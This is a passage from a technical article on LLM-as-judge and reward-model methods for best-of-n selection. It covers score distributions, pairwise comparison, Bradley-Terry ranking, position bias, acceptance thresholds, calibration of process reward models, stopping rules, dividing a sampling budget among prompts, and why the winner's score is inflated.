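| Llama 70B | 50.1, 42.5, 7.4 | 61.2, 27.1, 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7, 51.8, 12.5 | 38.9, 44.2, 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9, 69.0, 14.1 | 34.3, 33.8, 31.9 |

The finer scale reduced ties for all three judges but helped only Llama, which put most of the newly separated pairs in the right order. InternLM got only about half of them right, no better than random guessing, and Qwen did slightly worse.

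### The mean of the judge's distribution

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Software usually keeps only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8, 30% of a 9 and 10% of a 7, and gives answer B a 60% chance of an 8, 10% of a 9 and 30% of a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the mean is 8.2 for A and 7.8 for B, which puts A first.

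Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and three small open models. The judges graded pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench in which one answer was known to be better. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. These are the accuracies for two of the judges when they scored each answer alone, from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first.

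| Judge | Dataset | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of the pairs. The mean score ordered 72% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a random choice. Breaking those ties alone should raise accuracy by about 3.7 points, and the actual rise was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, and the actual rise was 7.1.

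With GPT-4o's most likely score, widening the scale to 99 levels slightly increased ties, to 20% of pairs. But when Wang and colleagues rounded the mean of the score distribution to the nearest whole number, the wider scale cut ties from 16% to 3%. The distribution contained information that the most likely score left out, even on the wider scale.

Asking the judge to explain its judgment before scoring narrowed the distribution of scores. GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 of the scale to 0.039, presumably because the score follows from the explanation the model has just written. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, explaining first lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 87.4%. Wang and colleagues tried only one brief explanation prompt for each kind of grading, on models from 2024, so the result may not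 hold for newer models that reason at length.

The mean doesn't improve every judge's rankings. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared several judges' rankings of the answers with GPT-5-mini's. For Llama 3.3 70B, the mean raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. For Qwen3 14B, it lowered the correlation from 0.40 to −0.15, which is worse than a random order. A developer therefore has to check the method on the judge they plan to use. The mean also treats the steps of the scale as equal, so relabeling the scores with uneven steps can change the ranking. This can't happen when answers are ranked by their most likely score.

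### Averaging repeated calls

Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, but a developer can instead ask for the score several times, with some randomness in the judge's output, and average the results. Single scores can vary a lot. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each grading ten times, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

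In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 232 conference submissions from their titles and abstracts. The Spearman correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.396 for one call per paper and 0.482 for the average of five calls. Most of that gain came from adding the second call.

Landesberg found a smaller benefit. Averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. A lower tie rate does not by itself show an improvement, because averaging can separate two answers by noise as well as by quality. In a simulation, the judge scored every answer once and rescored the top two only if they were close. This kept most of the benefit, with 51.0% accuracy from 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

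### Comparing two answers at a time

Landesberg tested pairwise grading on 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had already scored separately. This time GPT-5 was given both answers together and either picked the better one or called a tie.

| Method | Pairs tied | Right when not tied | Right with ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alone | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Comparing in pairs | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

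When GPT-5 scored answers separately, it gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. Its overall accuracy in direct comparisons ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

Both recovery figures equal twice the fourth column minus 100%, to within rounding, as they would if every pair differed in quality by the same amount. They therefore seem to reflect how often each method chose correctly, regardless of how much quality each choice gained. The sample also included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer. If both methods got all of those right, recovery on the other 6,500 pairs was about 15% for scoring and 58% for comparing, so the advantage of comparing is just as large without the easy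 pairs.

#### The test with four candidates

Landesberg also had two judges choose the best of four answers, once by scoring each answer and once by comparing all six pairs, and this time comparing pairs did worse.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scoring alone | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

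Six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as four separate scores. (Landesberg describes the version with four comparisons as matched to scoring in tokens, but at the same cost per comparison it would use 1.4 to 1.6 times as many.)

This can be consistent with the larger test. Comparison helps most on pairs that scoring leaves tied, because any accuracy above 50% beats a random choice there. On pairs that scoring separates, comparison helps only if it is more accurate than the scores. In the test on 7,000 pairs, scoring tied most of them and GPT-5 compared the tied answers well. In the test with four candidates, GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8%, so ties can't have caused much of a loss, and comparison could add more mistakes than it could correct. Landesberg doesn't explain why that figure is so far above the 21.0% in the main benchmark.

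GPT-4.1-mini's scores left plenty of room for improvement, but weaker judges may be worse at comparing answers than at scoring them alone. Wang and colleagues found this with Llama-3.1-8B. When they took the mean of each judge's distribution, Llama-3.1-8B's best accuracy on RewardBench was 79.3% for scoring and 74.2% for comparing, while GPT-4o reached 88.0% for scoring and 90.5% for comparing.

The test with four candidates was also small. In the main benchmark, 5,000 prompts gave a margin of error of about two points on recovery. Scaled for sample size, that margin would be about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. The difference between the two methods should vary less than either method's recovery alone, since both graded the same answers, but gaps of 14 and 11 points could still be due to chance. The results show that the large gain on pairs doesn't automatically carry over to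 four candidates, but they don't show that comparison is generally worse.

Another of Landesberg's results for four candidates points the other way. Using the comparisons from the 7,000 pairs to choose among four answers raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But the judge compared, on average, fewer than two of the six possible pairs per prompt, so the result depends heavily on which pairs it happened to be given.

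### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest way to rank candidates from comparisons is to count each one's wins, which is a form of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, instead gives each candidate a strength θ. This strength replaces the reward model's score in the formula for the probability that one answer beats another. The fitted strengths make the observed results most likely, or equivalently, minimize the sum of −log *P*(winner ≻ loser) over all comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the same loss for training a reward model, except that a network computes the strengths from the text of the answers.

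At the best fit, the number of wins that the model expects for each candidate equals the number it actually had. If every candidate meets every other equally often, a candidate with more wins must therefore have a higher strength, and the two methods give the same order. They can differ when some comparisons are missing, because the Bradley–Terry model takes the strength of the opponents into account and a simple count does not. (A candidate that never loses has no finite best-fitting strength, so software usually adds a small penalty on extreme values.)

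Judges can also give a probability for each comparison instead of just a verdict. In this invented example, each row shows the probability that a candidate beats each of the others.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Wins | Sum of probabilities | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.39 |
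| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0 | 0.95 | −0.61 |

A wins every comparison, so counting wins selects A. But A wins narrowly, while B beats C and D by a wide margin, so summing the probabilities selects B. A Bradley–Terry model that treats each probability as a fraction of a win also ranks B first. The fitted model gives B a 66% chance of beating A, although the judge gave B a 45% chance when it compared them directly.

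Counting wins uses only the direction of each preference. Moving every probability toward or away from one half leaves the count unchanged but can change the sums and the fitted strengths. The choice of B is therefore only as reliable as the sizes of the probabilities, which can be inaccurate. Landesberg checked GPT-5's probabilities on 490 pairs. Where its token probabilities gave the first answer an average 98% chance of being better, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better. Where the stated probabilities averaged 88%, the first answer was better 76% of the time, but where they were about 69%, it was better only 46% of the time. With a judge like that, a developer may do better to count wins.

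#### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each has one win, so counting wins leaves a three-way tie, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. A knockout tournament produces a winner, but the draw decides which one. If A and B meet first, A goes through and loses to C, but if B and C meet first, B goes through and loses to A.

Win probabilities can break a circular preference. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with 0.6, and C beats A with 0.55. Adding each option's probabilities of beating the other two gives 1.35 for A, 0.95 for C and 0.70 for B, so A comes first. This ranking is only as reliable as the probabilities.

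Circular preferences can arise even when the judging is careful. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every possible rating. It compares two answers by the probability that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. Suppose A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. A then beats B in five of the nine combinations, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine, although all three have a mean rating of 5. A grader that gives each answer a single score can't produce a circle, but here its scores would hide differences in the distributions.

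### Order of presentation, bias and cost

Judges often favor an answer because of where it appears. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, showing each pair in both orders. The models' answers changed with the order on 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, its choice matched that of human assessors in 85% to 93% of cases.

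One response is to count every contradiction as a tie, but that can bring back much of the problem that comparison was supposed to solve. A better method may be to average the probabilities before choosing. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 65% favors A. When Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1%, compared with 56.7% when they combined the verdicts. (The judge explained itself first and could also call a tie.)

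Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two orders works only if the judge is less certain in one order than in the other. Yu and colleagues found that when their models contradicted themselves after the order was swapped, they were more than 95% confident both times on about three-quarters of the pairs. The average is then very close to 50%, which is little help in choosing.

Landesberg cites *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that seeing two answers together can also amplify a judge's other biases. This may be because a difference in length or tone stands out more when the answers are about equally good. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't help with such a bias, because the order doesn't change either answer's length or tone.

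Comparing every pair of *n* candidates takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for four candidates but 120 for 16, and showing each pair in both orders doubles that. A knockout tournament needs only *n* − 1 comparisons, but one mistake can eliminate the best answer. Both methods should be compared with using the same number of calls to score each candidate repeatedly.

### When comparison only moves the scores

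Huang and Zhou evaluate scoring and pairwise comparison for paper reviewing by the orderings they produce and the decisions that follow from those orderings. GPT-4o-mini either scored each of the 232 submissions from 1 to 10 or compared them in pairs, with ten comparisons per paper on average. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into ratings with an Elo system, the method used to rate chess players, and then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 10. Elo uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model but updates the ratings after each result.

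The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. The Spearman correlation with the human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for separate scoring and 0.410 for comparison. But their decisions differed greatly when a paper needed a score of 6 to pass. Of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6, comparison rejected 66.4% and separate scoring rejected only 4.3%, because 97% of its scores were between 6 and 8.

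Huang and Zhou applied both methods to all 11,513 scored submissions to the same conference to separate order from placement. To compare decisions, they left out withdrawn papers and moved each method's pass mark until it rejected the true share, 59.5%. Moving the pass mark doesn't change any paper's rank. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for scoring but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for comparison. Comparison's advantage at the fixed pass mark was therefore due to where its ratings lay on the scale, which was partly a result of the stretching. Scoring also used about a quarter as many calls as comparison.

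Scoring ranked the original 232 papers better than comparison did, and its lead grew when both methods used five calls per paper. Its correlation was then 0.482, against 0.410 for comparison. However, its kappa at the fixed pass mark stayed near 0.05, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't correct scores that are all too high.

For selection, where placement doesn't matter, comparison broke ties but did not put better papers at the top. When GPT-4o-mini scored papers separately, it gave its highest score to 87 of the 232, so the best one could not be identified from the scores. If 20 of those 87 were picked at random, about 61% would be papers that reviewers scored 6 or higher, compared with 55% of the 20 papers that comparison ranked highest.

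The finding is less certain for best-of-n selection. The submissions were about different subjects, and comparing two unrelated papers may be harder than comparing two answers to the same question. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the updates, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons might have ranked the papers better. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of three judges for which both methods worked reasonably well. With Llama 3.3 70B, neither method's ranking correlated much with the reviewers' scores.

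## Thresholds, stopping rules and the reported quality of the winner

Best-of-n selection always returns an answer, even when every candidate is bad. The order of the scores can't distinguish four wrong answers from four excellent ones. To reject the winner, the system has to compare it with a standard, as in a criterion-referenced test. If the winner falls short, the system can decline to answer, pass the question to a person or draw more candidates.

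The simplest standard is a threshold, a score that the winner has to reach. It works even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided the developer sets it on the grader's own scale. Grader P, which divided every true quality by ten, rejected three good answers at a threshold of 0.4 but would have accepted all three at 0.04. In general, if a strictly increasing function *h* is applied to every score, the same answers pass when the threshold changes from *t* to *h*(*t*).

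To find the threshold, a developer needs answers of known quality and an idea of what mistakes cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. Returning an answer that is right with probability *q* then gains *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* on average, which is positive if *q* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The developer scores the labeled answers, finds the score at which about 80% of them are right, and puts the threshold there. (Answers above the threshold will be right more often than that, so a developer who looks only at their average will set the threshold too low.)

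### When the scale moves

One threshold can't work for two prompts whose scores have different zero points. A reward model might give a good answer 3 and a bad one 1 on one prompt, but 0 and −2 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold that accepts the good answer on the second prompt also accepts the bad answer on the first.

The scale can also shift over time, for instance when a developer switches to a new generating model. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the scores that 19 reward models gave to two Llama 3.1 models' answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's, because the larger model's scores were higher overall. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generating model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only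 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

Unit tests have no threshold to reset. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

### How strict to be

The right threshold also depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted candidates and gives no answer if it has accepted none. If the grader accepts a share *s* of all candidates, and a share *a* of all candidates are both correct and accepted, Iyengar shows that the system returns a correct answer with probability

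$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^n\big)$$

The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the rest of the expression is the chance that at least one candidate passes. In this invented example, 30% of candidates are correct.

| Threshold | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Success, *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
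| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 27% | 47% | 49% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 15% | 45% | 78% |

With one candidate, a threshold can only lower this kind of success, because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other candidate to return. A threshold may still be worth using, because the strict one reduces the share of cases with a wrong answer returned from 70% to 3.5%.

Iyengar found the same pattern with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, where a language model estimated the probability that each attempted fix was right. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so it must have rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. A planner used labeled examples to choose the threshold. It applied none for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one from four attempts on. Averaged over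 different numbers of attempts, the planner came within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, while the fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.6 points short. All these figures count giving no answer as a failure, so they don't show which threshold is best when a wrong fix is worse than none.

### Choosing n from a predicted success rate

Some systems decide in advance how many candidates to draw for each prompt. If each candidate is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* is correct with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To make that probability at least *C*, the system needs

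$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

candidates, rounded up. For *C* = 0.95 the numbers are as follows.

| Success rate *p* | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed | 2 | 5 | 14 | 59 | 299 |

Suppose a grader predicts a success rate of 0.5 when the truth is 0.2. The system then draws 5 candidates where it needs 14, and finds a correct one 67% of the time instead of 95%. The opposite mistake wastes nine candidates but does no other harm. Ranking the prompts correctly by difficulty doesn't help here, since the formula uses the value of *p*. (Even the 67% assumes that the grader can pick out a correct candidate whenever there is one.)

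Calibrated predictions can also lead a system to sample too few candidates. Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.9, half have 0.1, and the grader predicts 0.5 for all of them. The grader is perfectly calibrated, but the chance that at least one of five candidates succeeds is almost 100% on the easy prompts and only 41% on the hard ones, or 70% overall. Reaching 95% overall would take 22 candidates per prompt. A system that can't tell such prompts apart therefore needs an estimate of how uncertain its prediction is.

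### Process reward models that overestimate success

A process reward model scores a solution after each step, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested that reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models write solutions, cut each solution off at various points, and had the model that wrote it continue from there many times. They took the share of continuations that reached a correct answer as the true probability. That probability depends on which language model is writing, but the process reward model has no input identifying the language model.

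Park and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after they corrected the model. To calculate this error, they grouped predictions of similar size and averaged the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual success rate. The correction used no problems from AIME, a harder competition for high-school students.

| Writing model | MATH-500: before, after | AIME: before, after |
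|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.35, 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11, 0.09 | 0.51, 0.07 |

Overestimates made up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and at least 97% on AIME. The most striking improvement in the table is less impressive than it looks because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a grader that always predicted zero would also have an error of about 0.004.

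The correction replaces the model's last layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. For the 10% quantile, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the true rate should exceed the prediction about nine times in ten. Simpler corrections, such as isotonic regression, apply the same curve to every score. They work if the grader always overestimates by a similar amount, but a single curve can't correct a score of 0.9 when the true success rate is 0.8 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones.

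#### From the prediction to the number of samples

Park and colleagues then used the formula to choose *n*, with a target of 99% and a limit of 64 samples. They set *n* from the corrected model's 10% quantile and used the original model to choose among the candidates, because choosing requires only their order. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Writing model | One sample | 64 samples | *n* from original scores | *n* from corrected scores | Average *n*, corrected |
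|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 20 |

With the original scores, the formula allocated barely more than one sample per question, which removed nearly all of the benefit of sampling. With a target of 99%, it gives *n* = 1 only when the predicted success rate is at least 0.99. The test puts the original model at a disadvantage because it has to score each question before any of the solution exists, when there are no mistakes to find. The corrected model kept most of the accuracy with a quarter to two-thirds of the full sampling budget, though a fixed *n* of 15 or 20 might have done nearly as well on the easier combinations. On AIME it used more than 90% of the budget, so it saved little.

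Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, point out that separately trained quantiles can cross, putting the predicted 90% quantile below the 50% one. Their method uses conditional optimal transport to learn all the quantiles as one increasing curve. It then chooses the smallest *n* for which the success probability, averaged over the quantiles, reaches the target. This rule gives 22 candidates for the prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9.

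Raising the target from 50% to 99.9% hardly changed the number of samples or the accuracy with the uncorrected scores, but increased both with the corrected ones. R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best MATH-500 accuracy with about a tenth of the 64 samples.

On AIME, the correction reduced the calibration error for R1-Qwen-7B from 0.77 to 0.42, so predictions were still wrong by about 42 percentage points on average. Park and colleagues had reported 0.51 before correction for the same pair of models, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. The MATH-500 errors that Ma and colleagues report include problems used in training, which makes the corrected scores look better than they should. They add that their method can't produce useful estimates if the original model's ranking is unreliable.

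### When to stop sampling

A system can also decide after each candidate whether to draw another. After *k* independent candidates, the next one will beat the best so far with probability 1/(*k* + 1), whatever the scores. But whether another draw is worthwhile depends on how much better the next candidate might be, which can't be determined from rank order alone.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best rule in the 1970s. If every draw costs *c* and its value *v* comes from a known distribution, the searcher should continue until some draw reaches the value *z* at which the expected further gain equals the cost:

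$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-z,\,0)\big] = c$$

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side is (1 − *z*)²/2. With a cost of 0.02 per draw, *z* is 0.80, and the search takes five draws on average. The next table shows what happens if the grader's scores are an increasing transformation of the true values and the system applies the rule to them directly.

| Scores | True quality at which the system stops | Average number of draws | Average quality minus cost |
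|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| Squared | 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.79 |
| Halved | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.79 |
| Multiplied by ten | 0.94 | 15.8 | 0.65 |

All four versions rank the candidates in the same order. Squaring the scores widens the gaps near the top, so the system keeps searching until about the 85th percentile, but it loses little. Multiplying the scores by ten is much worse, because every gain looks ten times larger against the same cost. Adding a constant to every score would change nothing, since the stopping rule depends only on differences between scores.

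A reward model's scores have no natural unit in which to express the cost of computing another answer, and their spread differs from prompt to prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, get around this by measuring every score against a benchmark κ, the estimated 99th percentile of the scores for that prompt. A score *v* becomes

$$\min\left\{\frac{2}{1+e^{\kappa-v}},\;1\right\}$$

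which is twice the Bradley–Terry probability that someone would prefer this answer to the benchmark, with a maximum of 1. They treat the result as the chance that a user would accept the answer, and it can be compared with a cost. The benchmark removes differences in zero point but not in spread. An answer that scores 1 below the benchmark gets 0.54, and if every score doubled it would get 0.24.

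The system doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance, so it first draws a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to the upper half of their scores. It updates the stopping value after each new answer, erring on the high side to avoid stopping too soon. A developer who can't put a price on computation can set a target instead. With a target of 0.9, the search stops when the best score comes within about 0.2 of the benchmark.

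Kalayci and colleagues tested this method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For targets of 0.75 and above, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than a fixed *n* that reached the same average acceptance rate. The same reward model guided the search and measured the result, so this is evidence that the method finds high scores efficiently. The experiment didn't measure whether people would like the answers as much.

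Another option is to generate many candidates at once and stop them all early. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 solutions in parallel, asked for provisional answers along the way, and stopped everything when one scored above a threshold. On the MATH problems, their grader matched the best accuracy achieved with graders that look at one solution at a time, and the process used less than half as many tokens. They attribute this to better calibration. However, a threshold tuned on held-out problems needs only a score that means the same thing on every problem, and their grader was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

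### Dividing a budget among prompts

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) argues that when many prompts share a fixed budget, it is often a mistake to give the hardest ones the most candidates, as the formula for *n* does. Before any attempts are made on a prompt with success rate *p*, the chance that attempt *k* + 1 will be the first to succeed is *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. That chance is small for very easy prompts, which an earlier attempt will probably have solved, and for nearly impossible ones.

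Suppose three prompts have success rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and there are 24 attempts to share out.

| Method | Attempts on each prompt | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 8, 8, 8 | 1.64 |
| Formula for 95% success, with a cap | 5, 10, 9 | 1.71 |
| Best division | 6, 18, 0 | 1.83 |

The best division assigns no attempts to the hardest prompt. Bae tested the formula on large collections of stored answers, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, and gave it each problem's true success rate. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over equal division the formula achieved.

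| Problems and model | Average success rate | Possible improvement | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

Better calibration could not have helped on the hard problems, because the success rates were already exact. The formula uses the same target success probability for every prompt, which is the wrong target when the budget is too small to reach it.

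If a checker can confirm success, the system can drop each problem once it is solved. Bae found that in this setting, knowing in advance which problems are solvable matters more than the exact rule for choosing the next one. On MATH with the small Pythia models, using past results from a related model raised the share solved by 12 to 14 points over working on the problems in turn. The system used those results to sort problems into five groups, then took each group's typical success rate from other, labeled problems, so it needed only a rough ranking from the related model. When Bae added noise to the past results, the recommended rule lost its gain once their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

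Checkers that accept wrong answers do more harm when a problem leaves the pool as soon as any answer passes. On the hardest sets, where success rates averaged 1% to 9%, accepting 2% of wrong answers removed about 40% of the gain, and accepting 5% removed almost all of it. With more reliable checks, stopping at the first accepted answer is useful. In a simulation on programming problems, Iyengar found that it saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate. A version that used the saved budget on unsolved problems, and also picked the model separately for each attempt, raised the share of all problems solved by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

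#### Budgets for reward-model scores

Most prompts have no right answer to check against, so a system may have to use reward-model scores to divide its budget among prompts. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) uses batches of five prompts and an average of 120 answers per prompt. The method first draws 90 answers to each prompt and estimates the distribution of that prompt's scores. It then assigns the remaining 150 answers one by one to whichever prompt has the largest expected rise in its top score.

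On prompts from AlpacaEval, the median batch beat equal division in 54% to 62% of trials, depending on the models. Raman and colleagues also describe the method as competitive with equally divided budgets 20% larger. But their measure is generous. With a single prompt, an ordinary budget of 120 would count as competitive with one of about 131.

The paper reports how often the method wins instead of how much it gains, on the grounds that a reward model's values often mean something only in comparison with each other. But each win is decided by comparing sums of the top scores over five prompts. If the reward model spreads its scores twice as widely on one prompt, that prompt counts double in the sum and gets more of the budget, even though the order of its answers is the same.

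### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score is usually too high because noise pushes overrated answers toward the top. Suppose true quality and the grader's noise are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum.

| *n* | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

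Quality and noise vary equally here, so half of the winner's lead is noise. Selection still helps, since the winner of 16 candidates is 1.25 better than a random one, but reporting its score as its quality doubles the apparent gain. This overstatement grows with *n*, so a rise in the average score of the chosen answers is poor evidence that they are getting better.

Halving every score removes the overstatement without changing which candidate is chosen. The halved scores are calibrated, because candidates with a raw score of 2 have an average true quality of 1. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the problem for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). People who pick the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler likewise propose shrinking each estimate toward the value expected beforehand,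 with noisier estimates shrunk more. If some candidates' scores are noisier than others', this correction can also change which one wins.

Calibration on ordinary answers may still leave the winner's score too high. Suppose that prompts also differ in average quality, with a variance of 3, while quality within each prompt and noise each keep their variance of 1. Across all answers, real differences make up four-fifths of the variance in scores, so calibration multiplies every score by 0.8. But differences between prompts don't affect which answer wins. With 16 candidates, the adjusted top score averages 2.00, while the winner's true quality still averages 1.25.

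It is therefore safest to check calibration on the winners themselves. Kim and colleagues did this for best-of-64 selection on AIME by comparing each grader's score for the answer it chose with how often such answers were correct. Their grader, which processes all the candidates before scoring any of them, was better calibrated on its chosen answers than graders that score each candidate alone were on theirs. This is plausible because, if a score equals the probability that an answer is correct given all the candidates, it already accounts for the fact that the answer scored highest. The winner's score is then also correct on average.

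The same inflation affects thresholds. Suppose all the candidates are equally bad, with a true quality of 0, and their scores contain standard normal noise. A threshold of 1.5 wrongly accepts 6.7% of candidates when each is judged alone, but the best-scored of 16 passes 67% of the time. A developer who wants to reject bad winners therefore has to set the threshold using labeled winners, each chosen from as many candidates as the system will have in use.

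## Averages, combined scores and candidates from different graders

Developers also use graders to choose between two models. They run both on the same prompts, average the grader's scores for each, and keep the model with the higher average. Applying an increasing transformation to the scores can reverse that choice, even though it never reverses the order of any two individual scores.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Average after squaring |
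|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.325 |

On the first prompt A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, and on the second A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.8, so A has the higher average. Squaring the scores keeps their order on each prompt but reduces A's lead on the first from 0.4 to 0.24 and increases B's lead on the second from 0.3 to 0.39, which gives B the higher average. Someone has to decide whether the step from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth more than the step from 0.1 to 0.5, because the order of the scores isn't enough to determine it.

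Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the order of the averages. Any other increasing transformation also preserves the order of two systems if, with each system's scores sorted from worst to best, every score of one is at least as high as the corresponding score of the other. Pass-or-fail grades keep their order too, because with only two possible values every strictly increasing transformation amounts to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. With three grades, the order can change. If one system gets 2 out of 3 on every prompt and another gets 1 on half of them and 3 on the rest, which has the higher average depends on whether the transformation puts 2 above or below the midpoint between its values for 1 and 3.

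### Ranking systems by average score

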